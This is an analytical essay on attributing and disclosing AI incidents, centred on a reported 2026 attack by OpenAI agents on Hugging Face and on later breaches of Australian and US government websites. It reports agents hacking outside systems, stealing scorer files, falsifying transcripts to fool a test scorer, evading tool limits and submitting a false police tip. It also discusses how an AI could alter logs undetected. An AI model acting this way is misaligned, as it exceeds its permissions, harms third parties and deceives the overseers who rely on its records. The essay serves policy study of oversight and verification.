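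Some traditional clues could mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan treat duplicated effort as a possible sign of a large organisation with confused management. According to METR, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. During its active periods, one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's work. They also found several zero-days. An investigator who saw only the results could easily have suspected a large intelligence agency.

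The files the agents stole were a better clue. The agents had administrator access to much of Hugging Face's system, and the files they chose to copy included a 16-megabyte private archive and a 731-megabyte private file from CyberGym, another hacking test. Spies and ordinary criminals would have little use for those, but a rival AI company or someone who sells test answers might. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to understand how their own test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face could hardly have guessed that motive from its logs.

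Even an AI's own records need checking. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small. The agents were trying to convince the test's scorer that they had not cheated, and OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Still, a foreign government would have reason to ask for records that the AI could not have edited. Edwards points out that people can also disguise an attack as an accident or as incompetence. To avoid blame, a state could release an AI and announce that it had escaped.

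### The match between Hugging Face and OpenAI

The attacker in July 2026 was identified by comparing two companies' records. On 20 July OpenAI was still investigating what looked like a separate attack on its own network. It had followed the trail to an account at an online storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an outsider whose login details had leaked onto the internet, and agents had been keeping stolen data and attack code there since 9 July. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face.

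OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack.

Matching credentials alone don't prove that two companies are investigating the same attacker. On 10 July an agent had found the login details of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. OpenAI's report therefore says the two matching credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of the OpenAI server that the agents had used to reach the internet. An unrelated criminal might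 have picked up the same leaked credentials, but is very unlikely to have also used the same stranger's storage account and left behind the name of the same OpenAI server.

The match was also convincing because each company had collected its evidence separately and had not tailored it to fit the other's. The match came nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, even though both companies cooperated.

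If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the storage account and the hostname. The account would have led to a person who had only leaked a password. The hostname would have led to OpenAI, but not necessarily to its agents, because somebody could have broken into OpenAI's server and launched the attack from there, or planted the name to embarrass the company. A break-in at OpenAI would have seemed quite plausible on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking Hugging Face whether its own data was safe.

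Only OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, their messages to one another, and the details of the test they were taking. Those records showed that nobody had ordered the attack. A court might have been able to get them from an American company, but a foreign government probably could not have got them within days.

Showing that an AI was responsible would be even harder if nobody knew who had developed it. A thief might have stolen and altered the model, or it might be an open-weight model, whose developer would have no logs of what other people's copies had done. Investigators could perhaps capture a copy of the AI and compare it with known models. That might show which model it was, but not whether someone had given it instructions before it began.

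### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise about the attack on Los Angeles, suggests that a wrong attribution could matter a great deal. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied considerably between groups. The third had eleven analysts and one government staff member, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

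Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, the players had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind the attack.

Besides China and a rogue AI, the players considered terrorists, who would have called for a third response:

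| If the attacker was | Players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating it as an act of war and moving to forestall China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Working with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

China would be an enemy if it were behind the attack, but a partner if criminals or an AI were responsible. If the United States mobilised against China by mistake, it could lose the partner it most needed while the AI kept spreading. If it asked China for help and China was the attacker, it would reveal its defensive plans to an enemy.

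Players in all four runs worried about further attacks while they waited for better evidence, and indicated that uncertainty about whether more would come would push them towards more aggressive responses. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a quick way to identify an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

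The exercise is fairly good evidence that officials' choices would depend on attribution. But the organisers told the players who was responsible in the second turn, so it did not test whether the players could have worked this out themselves, how long that would have taken, or whether they would have believed it. A real briefing would have included a confidence level and probably a dissent from one of the agencies. RAND has suggested that players in future runs may get the means to analyse and attribute the attack quickly.

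### A worked example

Suppose the players had needed to use the week between the two turns to work out who was responsible. They could have extended Bayes' rule to three explanations by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then dividing each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 100%. All the figures here are invented.

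A government initially thinks an attack of this size is 60% likely to be the work of a state, 35% likely to be criminals, and 5% likely to be an AI acting alone. Investigators then report thousands of simultaneous commands at all hours, pages of reasoning generated by software, no ransom demand and no obvious political aim.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Result |
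|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 60% | 0.05 | 0.030 | 48% |
| Criminals | 35% | 0.02 | 0.007 | 11% |
| AI acting alone | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 40% |

The evidence is ten times more probable if an AI is acting alone than if a state is responsible. But the government had initially thought a state was twelve times more likely than an AI, so a state is still the leading suspect, at 48% compared with 40% for an AI. The players would have had about as much reason to confront China as to ask for its help.

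Now a developer comes forward with logs that match the victims' records, as OpenAI did. The chance of such a match is 90% if the developer's AI is responsible, and 1% if a state or criminals are. The probability that an AI acted alone rises to about 98%. A more sceptical government that started at 1% for an AI and 64% for a state would put the probability of an AI at only 11% after the forensic evidence, but at 92% after the match.

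On the same figures, the chance that no developer comes forward is 0.1 if an AI is acting alone and 0.99 otherwise. If none does, the first government's probability for an AI drops from 40% to about 6%, almost back to where it started, and its probability for a state rises to 76%. A developer that stayed silent could therefore lead governments to blame a state that had done nothing. The effect is smaller if governments expect developers to be less forthcoming. If they think there is only a 40% chance that the developer of an escaped AI would produce a match, silence lowers the probability of an AI only to 29%.

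A government that distrusts the developer's country may also doubt the match itself, because it might suspect that the country launched the attack and told the company to take the blame. Suppose it puts the chance of a match at 0.3 if a state is responsible, instead of 0.01. After seeing the same logs, it would then put the probability that an AI is responsible at only 71%, and that a state is responsible at 29%. The developer could not remove this doubt by repeating its account, but a check of the logs by someone the other government trusted might.

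Forensic traces will probably become less useful as states adopt AI agents of their own. If a state attack had a 0.25 probability of leaving the traces in this example, five times the original figure, the probability that an AI acted alone, given these traces, would be only 14%. A developer's match that the government trusted would still raise it to 93%.

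## Getting evidence from those with reasons to withhold it

OpenAI chose to come forward with the logs that established who had attacked Hugging Face. No law required it to disclose the attack, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). In a larger emergency, governments would need evidence from companies, agencies and victims, any of whom might expect to be better off withholding it.

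### What each holder risks

A developer that admits its AI has escaped gives the victims grounds to sue and regulators grounds to restrict it. *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised "legal consequences" after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Investors may also start to wonder whether the developer can control its products. The logs that would prove the escape may contain trade secrets about how the developer trains and tests its models.

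A company might also benefit from confessing. Siew recalls that when OpenAI first reported the attack on Hugging Face, sceptics suspected AI companies of showing off how capable their models were. A foreign government might discount an announcement for the same reason.

Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else will expose the incident, and the company will then pay the $100 million plus a penalty for hiding it. Silence is cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $900 million, because 10% of $1 billion is $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 50%, any penalty above $100 million makes admission cheaper. Making exposure more likely may therefore do more to encourage admission than raising fines.

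Governments have their own reasons to withhold evidence. A government's proof may come from an intelligence source that it would lose by publishing. The escaped AI might belong to a secret military programme, or might have got into one. Officials may also fear blame and national embarrassment, as some in China apparently did in the first weeks of COVID-19. But governments sometimes publish unflattering evidence. Britain's AISI reported the incident in its own tests a week after noticing it. Eleven weeks later, the model's developer, Anthropic, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had less to lose than a developer, because it had not built the model and does not sell it.

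Victims worry about their customers and about revealing a weakness to other attackers. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the organisations that Anthropic's models affected, partly because they asked not to be named. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on it within days, before it knew whose AI was responsible.

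### Concealment, delay, partial disclosure or ignorance

A company that has published nothing may be hiding what it knows, waiting until it knows more, or holding evidence it hasn't recognised. A company that has published something may have left out the part that matters. An outsider who confuses these cases could accuse an honest company of a cover-up or excuse a dishonest one.

Three dates help to show whether a company was unaware of a problem or withheld what it knew: when the evidence reached the company, when somebody there understood it, and when the company told those affected. A long gap before anyone understood the evidence suggests ignorance, and a long gap afterwards suggests delay or concealment. The second date is the hardest to find because it is usually in internal messages and incident tickets. An outsider can sometimes infer it from how the company behaved. OpenAI's agents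 were still running when it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, which suggests it did not yet know it was responsible.

Comparing accounts from two parties that hold evidence can show that one has disclosed only part of it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two companies' reports on the July attack. Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's omitted code, the prompt it had given the agents, and the agents' messages that its staff had already shown at a conference. Forlini allows that OpenAI may not have considered the prompt important for security. An omission looks more suspicious when it makes the company look better, as when OpenAI's first statement left out the alerts that staff had mishandled in June.

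Anthropic's missed incidents look like honest failures. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. When Anthropic searched its records in July, it used AI agents so that it could disclose quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No victim is known to have complained, so Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this if it wanted to conceal its failures.

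None of the disclosures discussed here is known to have followed outright concealment by a company. This is only weak evidence that concealment is rare, because nobody would know about successful concealment.

### The Australian websites

The Medicare break-in is unusually easy to date from the almost 100 pages of documents that the Australian government gave to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to reach non-public data at a government health institute. The agent then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

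The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search through billions of training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the break-in at Australia's Medicare website. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It described how the model had made the server run its instructions, and reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public on 23 September and called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*.

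Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a website about AI incidents, covers the nearly 14 weeks between the break-in and its announcement. OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise what had happened and another four to write to Services Australia, and the last two passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI appears to have been unaware of the break-in for the first eight weeks and to have delayed for the next four. It says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The post also relays a Guardian report that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Altman did not mention the breach. That would be concealment if Altman knew about it, but he may not have, since warnings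 had failed to reach OpenAI's leaders in July.

Information Age reports that Australian government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Later descriptions of the data differed. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, whereas Siew, drawing on Albanese's account, describes the data as "non-sensitive".

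OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the access to government websites and for the company's response. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon outlined changes that included immediate incident reporting. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, objected that the commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". That is a little harsh, since the apology had already promised changes, but OpenAI published it five days after Albanese had made the breach public.

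### American websites and the Philadelphia tip

OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 25 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had meddled with US government websites over the previous few months. Siew notes that OpenAI replied that these were not security breaches. A foreign government could reasonably ask who decided that, and on what evidence.

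Anthropic reported on 9 October that its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these much less serious than the incidents it reported in July and September. It notified every US agency involved and briefed the White House. It presents the report as part of an effort to publish such findings more often, so no outsider seems to have forced the disclosure.

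One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it published, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, Fortune reports, so they had the evidence for 81 days without knowing it. How much of that time counts as delay depends on when Anthropic found the tip.

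| Incident | When it happened | Developer recognised it | Developer told those affected | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

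Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of its first three incidents, although it had reached only two of them by the time it published. OpenAI took four weeks to contact Medicare. In every case, the developer knew about the incident before the victim did.

### The reporting laws

Three sets of rules now require, or soon will require, large AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
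|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
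| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to Booth, the two American laws require disclosure only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. California defines a "catastrophic risk" in roughly this way, but its list of critical safety incidents is slightly broader. The list covers harm from a catastrophic risk, any death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside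 a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under such a high bar "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported."

The European code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. For the company weighing an admission that would cost it $100 million against a 10% chance of exposure, California's $1 million fine would make almost no difference. If the company's turnover were $30 billion, the maximum European fine would be $900 million, just enough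 to reach the break-even point.

### The July attack under each law

None of these laws would have made OpenAI announce the attack sooner. It learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July under New York's law (which was not in force), 25 July under the European code, and 4 August under California's law.

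The long delay came earlier, when staff saw warning signs and did not understand them. If California's 15-day reporting period had started on 27 June, when responders found agents using a server as a message board, OpenAI would have had to report by 12 July, the day after the agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, in time for a warning. But a message board is not a critical safety incident, and the attack itself probably wasn't either, because it injured nobody. The agents also falsified transcripts to fool the test's scorer, which a lawyer might call deception of the developer, but it would be hard to argue that those small falsifications demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

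Booth reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the July attack. Bores also wrote that the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others. His claim about disclosure is plausible, because the legislature's text covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

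The European rules come closest to covering the attack, since the code mentions cyberattacks. But the Act regulates models that a company has put on the European market, and the agents ran partly on an unreleased prototype. OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't cover the prototype.

The Medicare break-in is a better test of the deadlines, because OpenAI knew about it for four weeks before writing to Australia. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the European code's and 27 August under California's. But the break-in would not have met California's definition, and a European report would have gone to Brussels instead of Canberra.

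Other governments would have seen little of any such report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. It allows officials to share them with the federal government but does not require anyone to send them abroad. The EU's AI Office can inform authorities in member states, but not the governments of the UK, Australia or China. Governments outside the EU may still first learn of an incident from a developer's blog post.

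### Whistleblowers and attorneys general

Employees can sometimes tell outsiders when somebody at the company first understood what had happened. One OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, but would speak only anonymously.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other engineers must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Hacking another company's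 servers would usually count as lawbreaking. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including, in some circumstances, those who go public.

The American protections help most when an employee already thinks something is badly wrong. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May might not have thought so. And neither California law was written for an employee who wants to warn a foreign government, even if the AI is attacking that government's servers.

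Only California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53. In New York, the attorney general will be able to sue over missing or false reports. State attorneys general can also demand records in an investigation before a company decides it has something to report. They do not answer to the president, which would matter if the White House wanted to protect a company or keep an incident quiet. But investigations and lawsuits usually take months, so they are more likely to deter future concealment than to produce evidence during an emergency.

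### The case against early disclosure

A short reporting deadline could flood governments with false alarms. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but Anthropic found only the four incidents it already knew about. No law would require a company to report raw flags, but a company facing heavy fines might report anything that could later look serious, and officials might then miss the report that mattered. A false alarm that led a government to shut down data centres would also make other governments less willing to believe the next alarm.

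Early reports are also more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's quick search missed an incident, and in July OpenAI reported that it had shut down a whole family of models, although one version was still running. A rival government could mistake an honest correction for evidence that the first report was a lie.

Disclosure may also help attackers. If OpenAI had published the Medicare flaw on 10 September, anyone could have tried to exploit it before Services Australia had confirmed that it existed. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay a private warning. However, even a private warning could help attackers if it has to go to a rival government. The evidence most likely to convince Beijing that an AI had escaped might include the previously unknown software flaws the AI was using, and American hospitals and banks might have the same flaws.

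The most serious worry is that reporting duties discourage companies from looking for incidents. Under all three sets of rules, the time limit for reporting starts only once the developer knows of an incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic did not have to search 481 million transcripts, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against it. Nobody can measure this effect, because there is no record of the searches companies decide not to make. Lawmakers could counter it by requiring companies to monitor their models and by reducing penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself.

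METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The logs would also help outsiders tell whether a company is delaying disclosure or doesn't know what happened. A brief private warning within days, followed by a public report once the facts are firmer, would address much of the concern about false alarms and attackers.

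Such a warning would still have to reach somebody who could act on it. Services Australia's cyber security centre operates around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

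## Having the evidence checked by a body that rivals trust

Services Australia could check OpenAI's warning by looking for the flaw on its own server. A rival government might not have such a simple test. If an American company sent Beijing logs showing that one of its AIs had escaped, Chinese officials would wonder whether the logs were genuine and what the company had left out, as American officials would about a Chinese company's logs. A verification body checks evidence for parties who do not trust one another. Governments have used such bodies for decades in disputes over nuclear tests and chemical weapons.

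The hardest government to convince is one that would gain by rejecting the findings. The body has a better chance if that government can examine the raw data with its own scientists, and if it agreed to the methods before it knew whom they would favour. Including staff from several rival countries also helps, because bias would be hard to hide. The body needs its mandate before a crisis, when nobody yet has a reason to block it. These measures will not make a guilty government confess, so a more realistic aim is to convince governments that have not taken sides, since an effective coalition probably needs some of them.

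### North Korea's nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway. About nine in ten of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories, spread across 89 countries, are working. The stations record waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna collects the data and gives every member state the raw recordings and the centre's analysis.

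When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, the explosion was small and the network was little more than half built. Even so, 22 seismic stations recorded it, and member states had a first estimate of its time, place and size within about two hours. Seismic waves can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Proof that the explosion was nuclear came about two weeks later, when a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that had drifted from North Korea. By then the UN Security Council, including China and Russia, had already voted unanimously for sanctions, five days after the test.

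Under the treaty, the organisation in Vienna supplies data and analysis, and each government judges for itself what happened. The organisation therefore did not accuse North Korea of anything. This arrangement gives an unwilling government less to attack. A body for AI incidents could work the same way, confirming which records are authentic and leaving governments to draw their own conclusions.

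But North Korea was an easy case, because it proudly announced its tests. A harder case came in August 1997, when American officials, who had good reason to distrust Russia, suspected it of a secret nuclear test after seismic stations recorded a small event near its Arctic test site. Seismologists outside government used openly available recordings to clear Russia, placing the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the site. By November a panel convened by the CIA had also concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion.

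### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere between Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a brief flash and then a longer one, because the shock wave hides the fireball for a moment. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, all from nuclear explosions. Many suspected an Israeli nuclear test, perhaps with South African help.

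President Carter's White House appointed a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way they had not in earlier explosions, and the panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and Los Alamos disagreed, and so did the Defense Intelligence Agency. Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon.

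The panel may have been sincere. But the government that chose its members would have had to decide whether to punish Israel if they had found otherwise. Outsiders also could not repeat the analysis, because much of the data was secret. Specialists still argue about the flash. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright made a fairly strong case that it was a nuclear test, based on underwater sound and radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep.

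The dispute has lasted so long mainly because the best evidence came from one ageing satellite owned by one country. Experts could always ask whether the instrument had gone wrong. A developer's logs would be open to the same doubt if no other organisation had recorded the same events.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began investigating reported attacks in Syria in 2014, but its fact-finding mission could establish only whether an attack had happened. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint team of the UN and the OPCW to name those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent.

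On 4 April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the opposition-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators considered the town too dangerous to visit, so they relied on witnesses, videos and samples that others had collected. But Syria had surrendered its declared chemical stocks a few years earlier, so laboratories could compare the sarin from the town with ingredients from those stocks. Both contained the same unusual impurities. On 26 October the team reported that it was confident the Syrian government was responsible.

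Russia had vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days earlier. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the team was disbanded. Russia objected that the investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun, had taken no samples at the air base the government's aircraft flew from, and could not account for every sample's history. These were real weaknesses, but Russia had accepted the team in 2015 and ended it when the investigators were about to blame an ally for a mass killing. The mandate needed regular renewal, and each renewal gave the accused government's main protector a chance to end it.

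OPCW members have no veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself determine who was responsible for attacks, and a new team took up the cases. In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In January 2023 it blamed Syria for a chlorine attack that had killed 43 people in Douma almost five years before. Syria refused to admit the team, and Russia called it illegitimate. Russia also emphasised leaked documents showing that some OPCW staff had disagreed with the earlier fact-finding report on Douma. Publishing such disagreements along with the findings might have done less damage than the leak.

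The findings gave other governments grounds for sanctions and prosecutions, which can wait for years. Governments would have much less time to respond to an AI that is copying itself.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Sceptics of an AI alarm would probably mention Iraq first. In 2002 the American and British governments asserted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. The Security Council voted unanimously that November to send inspectors back. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei's International Atomic Energy Agency looked for nuclear work. In less than four months Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

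On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the council satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Other governments could not question his sources. The story of the laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, who later admitted making it up. The United States also claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. When it finally gave ElBaradei's agency the documents behind this claim, the agency found that they were forged. ElBaradei told the council this on 7 March, and Blix estimated the same day that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March, and American investigators later established that Iraq had no stockpiles.

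The inspectors had a unanimous mandate, mixed staff and access to the sites, and they were far closer to the truth than the governments that overrode them. Some officials took the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so this was not absurd, but each empty site should still have made those officials at least a little less certain that the weapons existed.

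A government that suspected an AI of hiding on a rival's servers could fall into the same habit, because people expect such an AI to hide. It would help if the government stated, before any inspection, which results would change its mind. A verification body also has to be free to announce that an alarm is false.

False alarms also make people doubt later warnings, even true ones. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Eight days later the British parliament voted against military action by 285 to 272, and several members cited Iraq as a reason for doubting the intelligence.

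### Evidence that can be copied and altered

Computer logs are easier to falsify than evidence of a nuclear explosion, which other countries record on their own seismometers. Whoever controls a computer, possibly including an AI with administrator access, can often rewrite its logs without leaving a trace. The closest equivalent to a seismic network would be records that different organisations keep separately, such as victims' logs, network operators' traffic records and cloud companies' bills. The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records was convincing because the two companies kept them separately. However, an AI's developer may hold the only record of its reasoning.

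Developers could make later changes to their logs easier to detect by sending a cryptographic hash of them to an outside body every hour. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The outside body could not read the logs from the hashes, but if it was later given the logs, it could confirm that nobody had altered them since they were hashed. A hash does not prove that a log was accurate to begin with, so an AI could avoid detection by falsifying its records before they were hashed.

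The OPCW divides its samples among several approved laboratories, which have to pass regular tests. Software is easier to share because every government can have an identical copy. But sharing a copy of an escaped AI is more dangerous than sharing a small sample of contaminated soil, because a rival government could run the AI or let it escape again. It might be safer for investigators from several countries to examine the copy together in a single isolated facility, each using their own tools.

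The comparison with Syria's surrendered stocks applies better to AI. If developers deposited identifying data about their models with a verification body in advance, investigators could compare a captured copy with that data. They might still fail to recognise a retrained copy, and the body would have no data on a secret military model.

On-site inspection transfers least well from weapons to an escaped AI. The AI could leave a server before inspectors were allowed into the country, whereas a weapons factory stays where a satellite photographed it, at least for a while.

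### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to an independent inspection of an AI incident. METR carried it out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR reports that they received the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and that they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

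They saw raw data, but only what OpenAI gave them. They could ask for more but could not search the company's systems. They also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, and they revised their report considerably.

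To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good test because if OpenAI had withheld the most embarrassing transcripts, some messages would have matched no agent in the collection. But it depends on the board being intact. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board much, but cannot rule it out.

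OpenAI and the investigators settled the terms on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack. The investigators were to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated it. METR gives the official period covered as 26 June to 13 July, not the single week that Forlini reported, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July fell outside the period.

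OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

METR's incentives also give grounds for suspicion. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

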